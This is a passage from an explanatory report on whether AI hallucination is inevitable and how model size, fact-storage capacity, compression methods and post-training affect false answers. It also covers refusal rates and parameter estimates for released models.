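Other researchers study what any computer program could do, without using statistics. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) define hallucination as any difference between a model's output and the one correct output, which a "ground truth" function supplies for every possible question.

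Their proof uses diagonalisation, a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor devised to compare infinite sets. It starts with a table that has a row for every model at every stage of its training and a column for every question. The proof then defines the correct answers so that they disagree with the table along its diagonal. The correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on, so every model in the table is wrong about at least one question. If the correct answer to each question instead differs from the answers of all the models listed up to that point, each model is wrong infinitely often. The table can include every existing language model, so no architecture, prompt or training set avoids this result. A model cannot reliably check itself either, because a model combined with its own checks is also a row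 in the table.

The weak point in the proof by Xu and colleagues is that it constructs a world in which the models' answers are false. If model 1 answers "Paris" when question 1 asks for the capital of France, then the capital of France in that world is something else. For any fixed set of questions whose answers a program can compute, that program gets them all right. Xu and colleagues prove that no single training procedure succeeds in every conceivable world, but not that every model must fail in the actual world.

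A model can also be wrong infinitely often but still rarely, as *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues. For example, a model could be wrong on every question longer than a million words, which is infinitely many questions, and users might never notice.

Xu and colleagues do identify real questions on which current models must fail. One is to list every string of a given length made from two letters. At length 50 there are about 10¹⁵ strings, more than any current model could write out. Models must fail on others, such as deciding whether a complicated logical formula can be true, only if P ≠ NP, which is an unproved conjecture. These failures come from limits on computation and have little in common with making up a court case. Xu and colleagues concede that their proof does not account for hallucination on problems that a model has the computing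 power to solve.

OpenAI disputes claims that hallucination is inevitable by giving a counterexample. A program could use a database to answer questions such as what the chemical symbol for gold is, use a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, provided its database was correct.

The papers disagree less than their titles imply. Under Xu and colleagues' formal definition, "I don't know" counts as a hallucination whenever a correct answer exists, because it differs from that answer. OpenAI's program fails on nearly every question by that standard. In their discussion, however, Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their theorem for single models no longer applies once the system draws on outside knowledge. A later paper, *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World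 Assumption* (2025), argues that hallucination is inevitable because the world always holds more than the model has learned. A model could still abstain in that setting, as long as it can tell when a question goes beyond what it has learned.

### Compounding errors

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a prominent critic of language models, has made a simpler argument against the architecture. If each token has a 1% chance of taking the answer off course, the chance that a 100-token answer stays on course is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 1,000 tokens, it is about 1 in 23,000. On this view, long answers will almost certainly go wrong, however much the model is trained.

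The arithmetic is right, but it rests on three assumptions that don't fit well: that errors are independent, that every token carries the same risk, and that the model can never recover from a mistake. Most tokens in an answer are easy, and the risk is concentrated in a few, such as those in a name or a date. Training can also lower the error rate. At 0.01% per token, a 1,000-token answer has a 90% chance of containing no error. Recovery matters most. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each token, but once it has gone wrong, it has a 20% chance at each later token of returning to the right course. Then it is on course about 95% of the time (0.20 ÷ 0.21), however long the answer. Models do reach correct results after thousands of tokens of reasoning, which would be almost impossible if LeCun's assumptions held at a 1% error rate.

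Kalai and Vempala raise the more basic objection that producing text token by token is not in itself a statistical cause of error, because any probability distribution over whole documents can also be written as a chain of next-token probabilities. People also speak one word at a time. An ideal model would give a low probability to any opening it could not finish truthfully.

The argument is partly right. Real models have limited computing power for each token, and they can commit to an opening such as "The case that settled this was" before they have a case to name. Researchers have measured errors that snowball in this way, but the formula does not show that errors must grow exponentially with length.

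### The scaling exponents

In *The wall confronting large language models* (2025), Peter Coveney and Sauro Succi criticize how models improve with size, whereas LeCun criticizes how they write. Their argument starts from measurements that OpenAI published in 2020, which showed that a model's training penalty, or loss, falls as a power of the scale of the model and its training. The exponent is 0.075 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.05 for computation.

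With such small exponents, halving the loss would take about 10,000 times as many parameters, 1,500 times as much data or a million times as much computation. By comparison, the Monte Carlo method, which estimates a quantity from random samples, halves its error with four times as many samples. Coveney and Succi conclude that making language models as reliable as science requires is "intractable by any reasonable measure". They think the likely explanation is that the mechanism that gives the models their ability to learn also makes errors accumulate.

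The conclusion depends on treating loss as a measure of error, which Coveney and Succi warn is "not entirely correct". Zero loss would mean predicting every word of every text, which is impossible even with complete knowledge of the world. After "she had a tuna", both "sandwich" and "salad" are reasonable, so a model can incur loss there without stating anything false. A small fall in loss can therefore accompany a large fall in false answers or no fall at all. Loss also doesn't account for a model declining to answer, which is mainly how the newer model in OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison made fewer errors.

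The exponents also describe only one way of improving a model. Coveney and Succi's example of poor returns is GPT-4.5, which relied on size and pretraining. They contrast it with o3, which OpenAI tuned to reason. At most, they have shown that increasing size alone is an expensive way to reduce prediction errors. That supports Cringely's doubts about spending on scale, but not the idea that a smaller model would be more truthful. Under the same law, a model with 1/200 of the parameters would have about 49% more loss.

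### Base models, post-trained models and whole systems

A theorem shows that a calibrated base model must state falsehoods about arbitrary facts at a rate close to the share of such facts that appear only once in its training text. This holds for any size and architecture, so shrinking a base model does not remove this minimum. Nobody has proved a similar minimum for facts that appear often, for arithmetic, or for summaries of a supplied document.

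No theorem sets a minimum error rate for post-trained models, because post-training can break the calibration that the proof depends on. The inequality also implies that a model that makes no errors must have a large δ whenever the Is-It-Valid exam is hard. Such a model must write about obscure birthdays less often than people do. This is no loss in an assistant, but it narrows what the model will say. OpenAI cites work by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, and by Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues, which proves a related trade-off. For broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

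The database with a calculator shows that a whole system can be useful and never state a falsehood, if its records are right and it declines any question that the records and calculator cannot answer. OpenAI accordingly says that hallucinations are not inevitable, although accuracy will never reach 100% at any model size because some questions have no available answer. So mathematics does not rule out Cringely's claim that the 2Brains system cannot fabricate within its verified knowledge. It gives no reason to prefer his design either, since a trillion-parameter model restricted in the same way could offer the same guarantee. No theorem determines what share of people's actual questions such a system could answer without guessing.

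## Controlled experiments on size: filling models with facts and cutting models down

Kalai and Vempala's minimum error rate does not depend on a model's size, but it covers only facts that appear once in the training text. With facts that appear often, a small model may not have room to store them all. To test this, some researchers train models from scratch on facts they invented or took from a database, so they know exactly what each model could have learned. Others remove parts of trained models and see which abilities disappear.

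### How many facts fit in a parameter

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how many facts a model can store. They invented up to 20 million people, each with a random name, birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. A program wrote short biographies of these people in varied English, and the researchers trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters on the biographies alone.

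The information in random facts can be measured exactly, because nobody can work out one fact from another. One bit answers one yes-or-no question. A birth city chosen from 200 possibilities takes log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits, and a birth date chosen from 67,200 takes 16.0 bits. All the facts about one person, not counting the name, take 47.6 bits.

A model can also know part of a fact. If it gives the right city a probability of one half, it lacks one bit and holds the other 6.6. The researchers therefore computed storage from the training penalty, and counted the penalty only on names and facts, so that stock phrases in the biographies earned nothing:

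bits per parameter = *N* × (log₂ *N*₀ − name penalty + log₂ *S*₀ − fact penalty) ÷ *P*

Here *N* is the number of people, *P* the number of parameters, *N*₀ the number of possible names (160 million) and *S*₀ the number of possible combinations of facts. The penalties are averages per person, in bits. A model that perfectly stores the names and facts of 10 million people holds 516 million bits, or 51.6 bits per person, four of them for the name.

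When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter at their best, and none stored more than 2.3. At 2 bits per parameter, storing the facts about the 10 million people would take a model of about 260 million parameters. Depth, width and the choice of a GPT-2, LLaMA or Mistral design made little difference. With a little further training, the models could answer questions about the people, so they had learned more than strings of words.

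At 2 bits per parameter, 7 billion parameters hold 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this exceeds the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined, though they had to guess how much knowledge 20.5 billion words contain. A trillion parameters hold 2 trillion bits, about 250 gigabytes, which would fit on a laptop's drive. If Cringely's ratio is right, the 2Brains model can hold about one two-hundredth as many facts as GPT-4o. This limit doesn't matter as long as his separate store contains what users ask about.

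*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, but it measures something different. The researchers trained models on sequences of 64 tokens, each picked at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each sequence 704. A sequence can be stored in fewer bits using a model that predicts it well, and the researchers counted the bits saved as memorised. As they added more sequences, the total saving rose and then levelled off at a ceiling roughly proportional to the number of parameters.

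Some of the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter probably comes from the difference in tasks. The models trained on biographies also had to learn English and connect each fact to many wordings, while the others only had to store noise. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a third set-up and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter. The number of bits per parameter therefore depends on the method, but all three studies found that storage capacity grows roughly in proportion to model size.

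Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute that last point. They tuned the training of one-layer models much more thoroughly than earlier researchers had, and found that the width a model needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts. If that held for whole models, a small increase in size would make room for many more facts. But their count leaves out the table that stores a list of numbers for each name. To memorise 49,920 facts, a model needed 4,617 parameters outside that table and about 316,000 in it. When they counted every parameter, they found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter at the six largest dataset sizes, very close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure.

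Their other finding, which matters more for the size claim, is that facts that follow from one another take less room. If Ann is Bob's sibling, then Bob is Ann's, and a well-trained model can store the pair in less space than two unrelated facts. Many real facts are related in this way, so experiments on random facts probably understate how many facts a model of a given size can store.

### Room for patterns, not for copies

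At 3.6 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model can store about 29 billion bits. If it trains on 15 trillion tokens, as one of Meta's Llama 3 models did, it has room for about 0.002 bits per token. The model therefore cannot hold a copy of the text, and most of what it retains has to be patterns that recur.

Morris and colleagues distinguish unintended memorisation, which is information about particular examples, from generalisation, which is information about the process that produced them. A model that correctly answers "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" may have memorised the answer or learned to multiply. On ordinary web text, their models memorised examples until they reached capacity. With more text, they memorised less of each example and began to predict new text better.

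### The knowledge-graph experiment

In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) directly linked model size to hallucination. They used a Google database in which each fact has three parts, such as an album, the relation "has track" and a song. They trained models of 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters on these facts, then gave each model the first two parts of a fact and asked for the third. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it matched none of the answers in the training data. The training data contained every right answer and no wrong ones, so hallucinations could not be explained by missing or false information in the data.

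For a fixed set of facts, larger models trained for longer hallucinated less. For a fixed model size, adding facts increased hallucination. The largest model, after up to 200 passes through about 6.5 million facts, still got around 5% of them wrong. To reach 5%, a model had to be about ten times larger than the size that DeepMind's earlier Chinchilla study had found to make the best use of a given amount of training compute.

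This is some of the clearest evidence that cutting size can increase hallucination, but the remaining 5% was probably not caused by a lack of room. Even at one bit per parameter, the lower rate that Allen-Zhu and Li found after 100 exposures, the largest model had room for about 250 bits per fact, and a date takes 16 bits. Part of the 5% came from sampling answers at random according to their probabilities. Always choosing the most probable token lowered the rate to about 1.5%, although the model then produced fewer of the correct answers to questions that had several.

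Size helped much less with facts outside the training data. Every model got at least half of those wrong. Learning the training facts thoroughly took 20 or more passes, and that much training made the models worse on new facts. None of the models had learned to output "I don't know", so each had to guess.

Hron and colleagues also trained detectors to flag false answers, and report that larger models' errors were harder to detect. But the experiment does not show whether those errors were subtler or just rarer. The researchers scored detectors partly on precision, the share of flagged answers that really are false, and precision falls when errors become rarer. Suppose a detector catches 80% of false answers and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. If half of a model's answers are false, 94% of the detector's flags are right. If only 5% are false, 46% of the same detector's flags are right. Hron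 and colleagues wrongly treat their score as independent of how common errors are.

### Facts compete for space

Real training text mixes the facts a developer cares about with a great deal else. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful biographies with seven parts junk, the models' capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20, even though each fact appeared 100 times in training. Starting every useful passage with the same marker, much as a web address identifies a Wikipedia page, reduced the drop to a factor of two. The models learned to retain more from the marked text even though nothing labeled it as the better source.

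Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found that the loss can be almost total. They mixed 320,000 invented biographies into educational web text. Models below a certain size learned almost none of the biographies, and above that size recall quickly rose to more than 60% of the facts. When biographies made up a fifth of the text, a 70-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing even after training on each one about 3,000 times. By Allen-Zhu and Li's figures, the biographies would have filled only about a tenth of that model's capacity.

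Their explanation is that training uses each bit of capacity where it reduces the total penalty most. In a small model, learning common patterns of web text always reduces the penalty more than learning one person's birthday. A larger model has capacity left after learning the most valuable patterns, and at some point birthdays become the next best use of it. A small model trained on the same text as a large one may therefore know almost nothing about some subjects, rather than a proportionate share of each.

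But developers can also change the training text. Gu and colleagues got small models to learn many more biographies by including fewer of them and repeating each more often, or by rewriting them more compactly. Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026), in *Cram Less to Fit More*, used the training penalty to choose which facts to leave out. With this method, a model with 110 million parameters memorised 1.3 times as many facts from Wikipedia as with standard training, and matched a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the full dataset.

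That tenfold reduction shows that ordinary training wastes space, and it is the best support in these experiments for the view that models are larger than they need to be. However, the researchers did not select facts for the larger model in the same way, and it might have pulled ahead again if they had. The smaller model also cannot have learned the facts they dropped, so the method suits a developer who knows in advance which facts users will need.

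A theorem in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) connects this shortage of space to false answers. It applies to a model that must accept or reject claims about random facts, where true claims are rare among plausible false ones. If the model has *b* bits of memory per fact and accepts every true claim, it must also accept at least a fraction 2⁻ᵇ of the false ones. With 10 bits, that is one in 1,024. A birthday has 364 wrong dates, so at that rate the model would accept a wrong date for about a third of people.

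More memory lowers this minimum quickly, but rejecting some true claims lowers it too. If the model accepts only half of the true claims, the minimum with the same 10 bits falls from one in 1,024 to about one in 4 million, because the model can in effect use all its memory on half of the facts. Abstaining can therefore lower the minimum as much as more than doubling the memory would. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that the memory available for such facts is in practice orders of magnitude smaller than the parameter count suggests, because structured knowledge takes up most of the room.

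As a result, estimates for real databases vary widely. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise all of Wikidata, a public database of facts. Basareh and colleagues object that the models behind this estimate were trained for only 50 to 200 passes, even though recall was still improving at 1,000.

### Four ways to shrink a finished model

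**Pruning** sets some parameters to zero. Removing the smallest ones works poorly, because a small parameter that multiplies a strong signal can matter more than a large one that multiplies a weak signal. Wanda, a widely used method, runs sample text through the model and scores each parameter by its size times the typical strength of its input. It removes a parameter of 0.5 with an input of 0.1, which scores 0.05, before a parameter of 0.1 with an input of 2, which scores 0.2.

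**Layer removal** takes whole layers out of the model. Each layer adds a correction to the lists of numbers passing through it, so an engineer can delete a layer and send its input straight to the next one. If the correction was small, the output changes little.

**Quantisation** keeps every parameter but stores it less precisely. A 16-bit parameter can take about 65,000 values, while a 4-bit parameter can take only 16. Quantisation software divides the parameters into groups, chooses a scale for each group and rounds every parameter to the nearest available value. If the available values are 0.1 apart, 0.234 becomes 0.2. Better methods, such as GPTQ, round some parameters and then adjust the remaining ones to offset the rounding errors.

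**Distillation** trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". After "The capital of Australia is", the teacher might give Canberra a probability of 90% and Sydney 7%. The student learns to match all the teacher's probabilities, which contain more information than the correct word alone. To save time, engineers often start with a cut-down copy of the teacher and then use distillation to restore the performance lost in cutting.

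von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, compared these methods on the same models. The table shows what Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, retained after each, as a percentage of its original scores.

| Method | Knowledge | Reasoning | Following instructions | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning half the parameters (Wanda) | 84 | 40 | 73 | 89 |
| Pruning two in every four (Wanda) | 61 | 31 | 44 | 56 |
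| 8-bit quantisation (SmoothQuant) | 97 | 88 | 96 | 91 |
| 4-bit quantisation (AWQ) | 100 | 87 | 100 | 91 |
| 4-bit quantisation (GPTQ) | 100 | 81 | 89 | 93 |
| Half the layers removed, then distillation | 92 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| Narrower layers, then distillation | 95 | 61 | 45 | 54 |

Quantisation does by far the least damage. At 4 bits, the file shrank from 15.0 to 5.4 gigabytes and the model's knowledge score barely changed. Pruning half of the parameters did much more damage, hardly increased the speed, and saved no space because the file still stored the zeros. Removing exactly two parameters in every group of four let the graphics chip work about 70% faster, but the model's scores fell further.

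Going below 4 bits reduces performance more, particularly for small models. In one set of results, storing parameters in 3 bits reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, by 42%, but a 70-billion-parameter model's score by only 14%.

The high knowledge scores at 4 bits seem to conflict with Allen-Zhu and Li, who found that 8-bit storage did not reduce their models' capacity but 4-bit storage cut it from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7. However, their models were filled with random facts, so the loss of precision at 4 bits erased some of them. Llama's scores probably held up because it stores the common facts in school and university tests securely enough to survive rounding. If so, the knowledge scores in the table are weak evidence of how well it keeps obscure facts.

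In 2024, Andrey Gromov and colleagues reported that models could lose many of their deeper layers with little effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. But the same cuts seriously harmed other abilities. One model's score on GSM8K, a test of math word problems, fell from 50.0 to 10.6 when a fifth of its layers were removed. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found that middle and deep layers are essential for reasoning and for writing longer answers. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) found that further training did not fully repair the damage, with deficits in reasoning and arithmetic persisting after nearly 100 billion tokens.

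### Which abilities go first

The table suggests that compression preserves knowledge but damages reasoning, as von Rad and colleagues conclude. Part of that pattern comes from how the tests work. MMLU has four options per question, so random guessing scores about 25, while a model that cannot do arithmetic scores about zero on GSM8K. Pruning half of Llama's parameters lowered its MMLU score from 61.4 to 40.6, about two thirds of the original. Llama retained 43% of its MMLU points above chance and 25% of its GSM8K score, so there is still a gap, but it is much smaller than in the raw scores.

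The same correction removes the gap between MMLU and GSM8K for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. After the same pruning, the model kept 90% of its above-chance MMLU score and 87% of its GSM8K score, but only 56% of its score on a harder mathematics test. After layer removal and distillation, however, Llama kept almost all of its MMLU score but only 39% of its GSM8K score, so the scoring does not explain the damage to reasoning in that case.

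Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, make this criticism systematically. They recalculated 13 published rankings of which abilities are most fragile, correcting for chance or comparing tests with the same answer format. In nine, the differences between abilities shrank, vanished or reversed. They then damaged each of eight models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, in seven ways, including pruning, quantisation and random noise, and tested them on 16 short-answer tasks in four answer formats.

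Within each model, tasks failed in much the same order whatever the type of damage. Three things predicted the order:

- how strongly the intact model preferred the right answer to the best wrong one
- how common the answer was in a large body of training text
- how much the model had to write

As the model was cut down, it could still pick an answer from a list after it could no longer write just the answer. It failed earliest when it had to write the answer inside a strict template, often because it broke the template rather than because it had lost the answer.

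Rare facts were more fragile than common ones under every type of damage. Models were more likely to keep a capital city if it appeared often with its country in the text. This helps explain why some studies find that knowledge survives compression and others find that it disappears, since the result depends on which facts they test. *ACE-Compression* (2026) similarly reports that broad knowledge holds up while fine-grained, rare and context-dependent abilities weaken first.

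In Wang and Bagci's experiment, when a damaged model lost a capital, it usually named a more common one in a fluent answer of the right form, and its confidence fell more slowly than its accuracy. Without an answer key, none of the warning signs they tried reliably showed how much a model had lost. Shrinking a model can therefore cause hallucinations, turning correct answers into confident false ones even when its average score looks good.

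Ordinary measures of text prediction can miss losses of this kind too. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), researchers removed attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. Careful removal left the models at least as good at predicting Wikipedia text but less able to reproduce passages from their training data. This loss is an advantage for privacy or copyright.

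There is less evidence on long documents. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) cites earlier work that found losses in long-context use. For long answers, the order that Wang and Bagci found held in only 10 of 16 combinations of model and task, and multi-step reasoning became more fragile under pruning.

The largest gap in the evidence is whether a compressed model still says "I don't know" when it should. The truthfulness column in the table, which fell by 7% to 46%, does not isolate this. It combines resistance to hallucination and misinformation with a reluctance to flatter users. If confidence persists as accuracy falls, as Wang and Bagci found, a model that used to abstain well could start to guess, but this is an inference.

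Which parameters can be removed also depends on the sample text used to guide pruning, which is usually general web text. When von Rad and colleagues used mathematics and science problems instead, a pruned Llama's GSM8K score rose from 36.9 to 55 with the same number of parameters removed. Pruning with web text had removed parameters needed for arithmetic because the model seldom used them on that text.

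### Removable afterwards, useful during training

Parameters that an engineer can remove from a finished model may still have helped to train it, and the history of pruning suggests how.

In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018), Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin trained small image-recognition networks, removed the smallest parameters, reset the rest to their values from before training and trained again. The reduced networks, often no more than 10% to 20% of the original size, did as well as the full ones. The same reduced networks did worse when given new random starting values. Frankle and Carbin proposed that a large network contains many possible smaller networks, a few of which, like winning lottery tickets, happen to start from values that train well. Extra parameters would then make a network more likely to contain one of these.

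Finding the winning ticket required training the large network in full, so the method showed that a small trainable network existed but did not give developers a way to get one with less computation. Distillation has a similar limitation because it needs a large teacher. It can also require a lot of computation itself. *UniComp* estimates that the two distilled versions of Llama took 120 to 140 hours on a large cluster, whereas pruning with Wanda took 41 seconds. These methods reduce the computation needed to run models, but they do not show that the industry could have avoided training the large ones.

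A second finding, called double descent, undermines the older statistical rule that a model with too many parameters must predict badly. As researchers enlarge a model, its errors on new data first fall and then rise, as the rule predicts. The errors peak when the model has just enough parameters to fit every training example, and then fall again. At the peak, the model can typically fit all the examples, including the faulty ones, in only one way, and that fit tends to be contorted. A larger model can fit them in many ways, and training tends to settle on a smoother fit.

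Morris and colleagues found the same peak by changing the amount of training data instead of the size of the model. Errors on new text rose as the training set approached the model's capacity in bits, and fell once it exceeded that capacity. They suggest that when a model can no longer store each example separately, it has to share information between examples, and so learns general patterns.

Double descent explains why surplus parameters need not do harm, but it does not show that language models have a surplus. Today's models train on far more text than they could memorise, which puts them far from the double descent peak, on the side where data exceeds capacity. At least for rare facts, they are closer to having too little capacity than too much.

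### From test models to frontier models

The largest models in these experiments had half a billion parameters (Allen-Zhu and Li) and 1.6 billion (Hron and colleagues), while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Applying Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of 2 bits per parameter to Kimi K3 means extrapolating to a model more than 5,000 times larger than any they tested. The estimate held across a 500-fold range of sizes, so it is a reasonable first estimate for Kimi K3, but nobody can test it directly on a model whose training text mixes facts, opinions, code and repetition.

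Allen-Zhu and Li also trained mixtures of experts, with 32 experts and only 8.8% of the parameters active for each token. Dense models with the same total number of parameters held only about 1.3 times as many facts. For storing facts, total parameters therefore matter much more than active ones. Parameters that are idle for a given token still store facts, so a small active share doesn't by itself show that a model is bloated. Kimi K3 is sparser than anything in that experiment, with 3.7% of its parameters active, so it could fall further short of a dense model of the same size.

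Researchers also disagree about whether compression hurts larger models more or less than smaller ones. In *UniComp*, which tested models of up to 70 billion parameters, larger models generally lost less performance. Reasoning models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters kept only 6% to 25% of their GSM8K scores after pruning. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* argues that compression hurts more as models grow, based on a task in which the model must retrieve a name from the prompt. Both papers could be right about different abilities. If larger models do have more spare capacity, that would support the claim that they are bigger than many tasks need.

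The experiments that train models from scratch are limited in a more basic way as evidence about hallucination. They measure what a model fails to remember, but not whether a released assistant with the same gaps would decline to answer or look the fact up.

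## Comparisons of released models: what size buys

Released models differ in training text, age and design as well as size, so the effect of size is harder to isolate than in those experiments. By 2026, developers had released enough models for researchers to separate the effect of size from that of release date. Two major studies did this, one with standard benchmarks and the other with obscure facts, and got opposite results.

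### Ability per parameter

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, proposed a measure called capability density:

density = effective size ÷ actual size

A model's effective size is the number of parameters a standard reference model would need to get the same test score. A 4-billion-parameter model that does as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

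To estimate effective sizes, the researchers trained six small reference models, with 5 million to 828 million parameters, on varying amounts of text. They measured each model's loss on worked answers to test questions and fitted a formula to the results:

loss = *aN*^(−α) + *bD*^(−β)

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. Models this small mostly guess on real tests, so the researchers used larger, well-trained models to fit a second curve, which converts loss into a test score. They then worked backwards from a model's score to a loss, and from that loss to its effective size. The five tests covered academic knowledge, logic puzzles, mathematics and programming.

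Among 29 open base models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. Llama-1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while two models from 2024 reached about 3. Later work usually gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, or nearly elevenfold growth a year.

At that pace, a model 1/200 the size of GPT-4o could match it on such tests after about 27 months, around August 2026, if GPT-4o performed as well for its size as the best open models of its time. Cringely's ratio is therefore believable for this kind of test.

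But the law overstates the gains from better design. Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise in density largely to more and better training text. Their reference model trains on 1 trillion tokens, whereas Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion, so a developer can raise a small model's density just by training it on more text. Some developers also put material resembling the tests into pretraining, which inflates their scores. Xiao's team has an interest in the measure because they make MiniCPM, a series of small models that Tsinghua University promotes for their high density.

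Xiao and colleagues checked smaller models made by pruning or distilling larger ones, and only Google's Gemma-2-9B was denser than the model it came from.

### Obscure facts

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, released in April 2026 and later revised, Bojie Li, chief scientist of the startup Pine AI, tested whether factual knowledge follows the same trend. He wrote 1,400 questions whose answers nobody could work out from other knowledge. Many ask when a particular museum, bridge or university was founded. Others name a computer scientist and ask for the person's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author.

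Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of obscurity using six "landmark" models of increasing size. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if the third landmark answers it correctly and the second does not. The seventh tier holds questions that none of the six answered correctly. A model's score is the share of questions it gets right, averaged over the tiers, with no deduction for wrong answers.

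Li then compared scores with size for 93 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They ranged from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 15.9 percentage points to the score, and size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores (an R² of 0.91).

The gain depended on how obscure the facts were. In the easiest tier, a tenfold increase in size added only 7 points, because even small models answered most of the questions correctly. In the third and fourth tiers it added 28 to 30 points. In the seventh it added 2, because almost no open model could answer those questions.

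On Li's line, a model 200 times smaller scores about 37 points lower. GPT-4o scored 65.4%, so an ordinary model smaller by Cringely's ratio would score about 29% from memory alone.

Li also tested whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size. If density doubles every 3.5 months, a model released 3.5 months later should score as well as an older one twice its size. Doubling the size adds about 4.5 points on a 100-point scale, so scores at a fixed size should rise by about 1.29 points a month. Across 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

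Scores that developers published for their own models show how this differs from other tests:

| Test | What it mostly measures | Models compared | Variation explained by size (R²) | Rise per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Advanced science reasoning | 30 | 0.52 | 1.99 points |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge and reasoning | 25 | 0.69 | 0.82 points |
| MMLU | Academic knowledge | 30 | 0.71 | 0.58 points |
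| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 points |

The SimpleQA result covers only ten models, but it matters most because Li did not choose the questions. In his own test, he discarded questions that a smaller landmark answered and a larger one missed, so some of the link between score and size comes from how he selected the questions. OpenAI wrote SimpleQA for another purpose, and scores on it also rise with model size.

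A second worry is that newer models decline to answer more often, which could hide an increase in what they know. But the first version of Li's study deducted points for wrong answers, so declining scored better than answering wrongly, and the trend was still flat. Sturb and LawrenceC reran that version with several changes of method in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026), and the result held each time.

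The flat trend shows only what developers have done so far, and few of them have tried to make small models memorise obscure facts. Ye and colleagues' tenfold saving, which came from choosing which facts to train on, suggests that developers could do somewhat better. Still, the evidence so far suggests that released models are not much larger than they need to be for broad knowledge, since a model needs many parameters to know obscure facts without looking them up.

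Those parameters don't all need to be active at once. Among 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted scores better than active ones (R² of 0.67 against 0.41), which agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that idle experts still store facts. Sturb and LawrenceC point out that the gap is partly an artefact, because most of these models have similar numbers of active parameters. In the first version of the study, estimates of a model's size were typically off by a factor of 1.49 using total parameters and 1.69 using active ones.

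### Refusals and wrong answers

Li's test scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so a model that declines questions it could answer scores as if it lacked the facts. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.9%, which corresponds to about 236 billion parameters, while the earlier Opus 4.5 was estimated at 892 billion. Li does not conclude that Anthropic shrank the model, because later Opus models decline far more often. Anthropic's Sonnet line also shows more declined questions and a lower score. In the fifth tier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15% of questions and its successor, Sonnet 4, declined 85%. Sonnet 4's overall score was 21.5 points lower. Sonnet 4 may still hold the facts it declined to give, but the test cannot show whether it does.

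The refusals also show how models behave when they don't know an answer. For the three most obscure tiers, Li calculated the share of each model's failures that were wrong answers rather than refusals.

| Models | Wrong answers as a share of all failures |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini (OpenAI) | 98–99% |
| Smaller Gemma models (Google) | 89–97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 35% |
| Claude models, average (Anthropic) | 11% |
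| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 10% |
| GPT-5 mini and nano (OpenAI) | 3–4% |

Size does not explain this ranking. GPT-4.1 scored well enough to suggest it has more than 2 trillion parameters, yet it guessed almost every time, while the smallest GPT-5 models almost always declined to answer. Both generations come from the same company, so post-training is the most likely cause of the difference.

Error rates also depend on the kind of fact. Models gave wrong answers to 37–47% of questions about founding years, where any four-digit number looks plausible, but to fewer than 1% of questions about capitals.

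### The size of closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish parameter counts for their leading models. Li's method can estimate them by finding the size at which an open model would get the same score, but the estimates have changed a lot.

| Model | Li's first version | Sturb and LawrenceC's correction | Li's revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7 trillion | 1.5 trillion | 4.7 trillion |
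| GPT-5 | 4.1 trillion | 1.3 trillion | 2.0 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.0 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 0.74 trillion |

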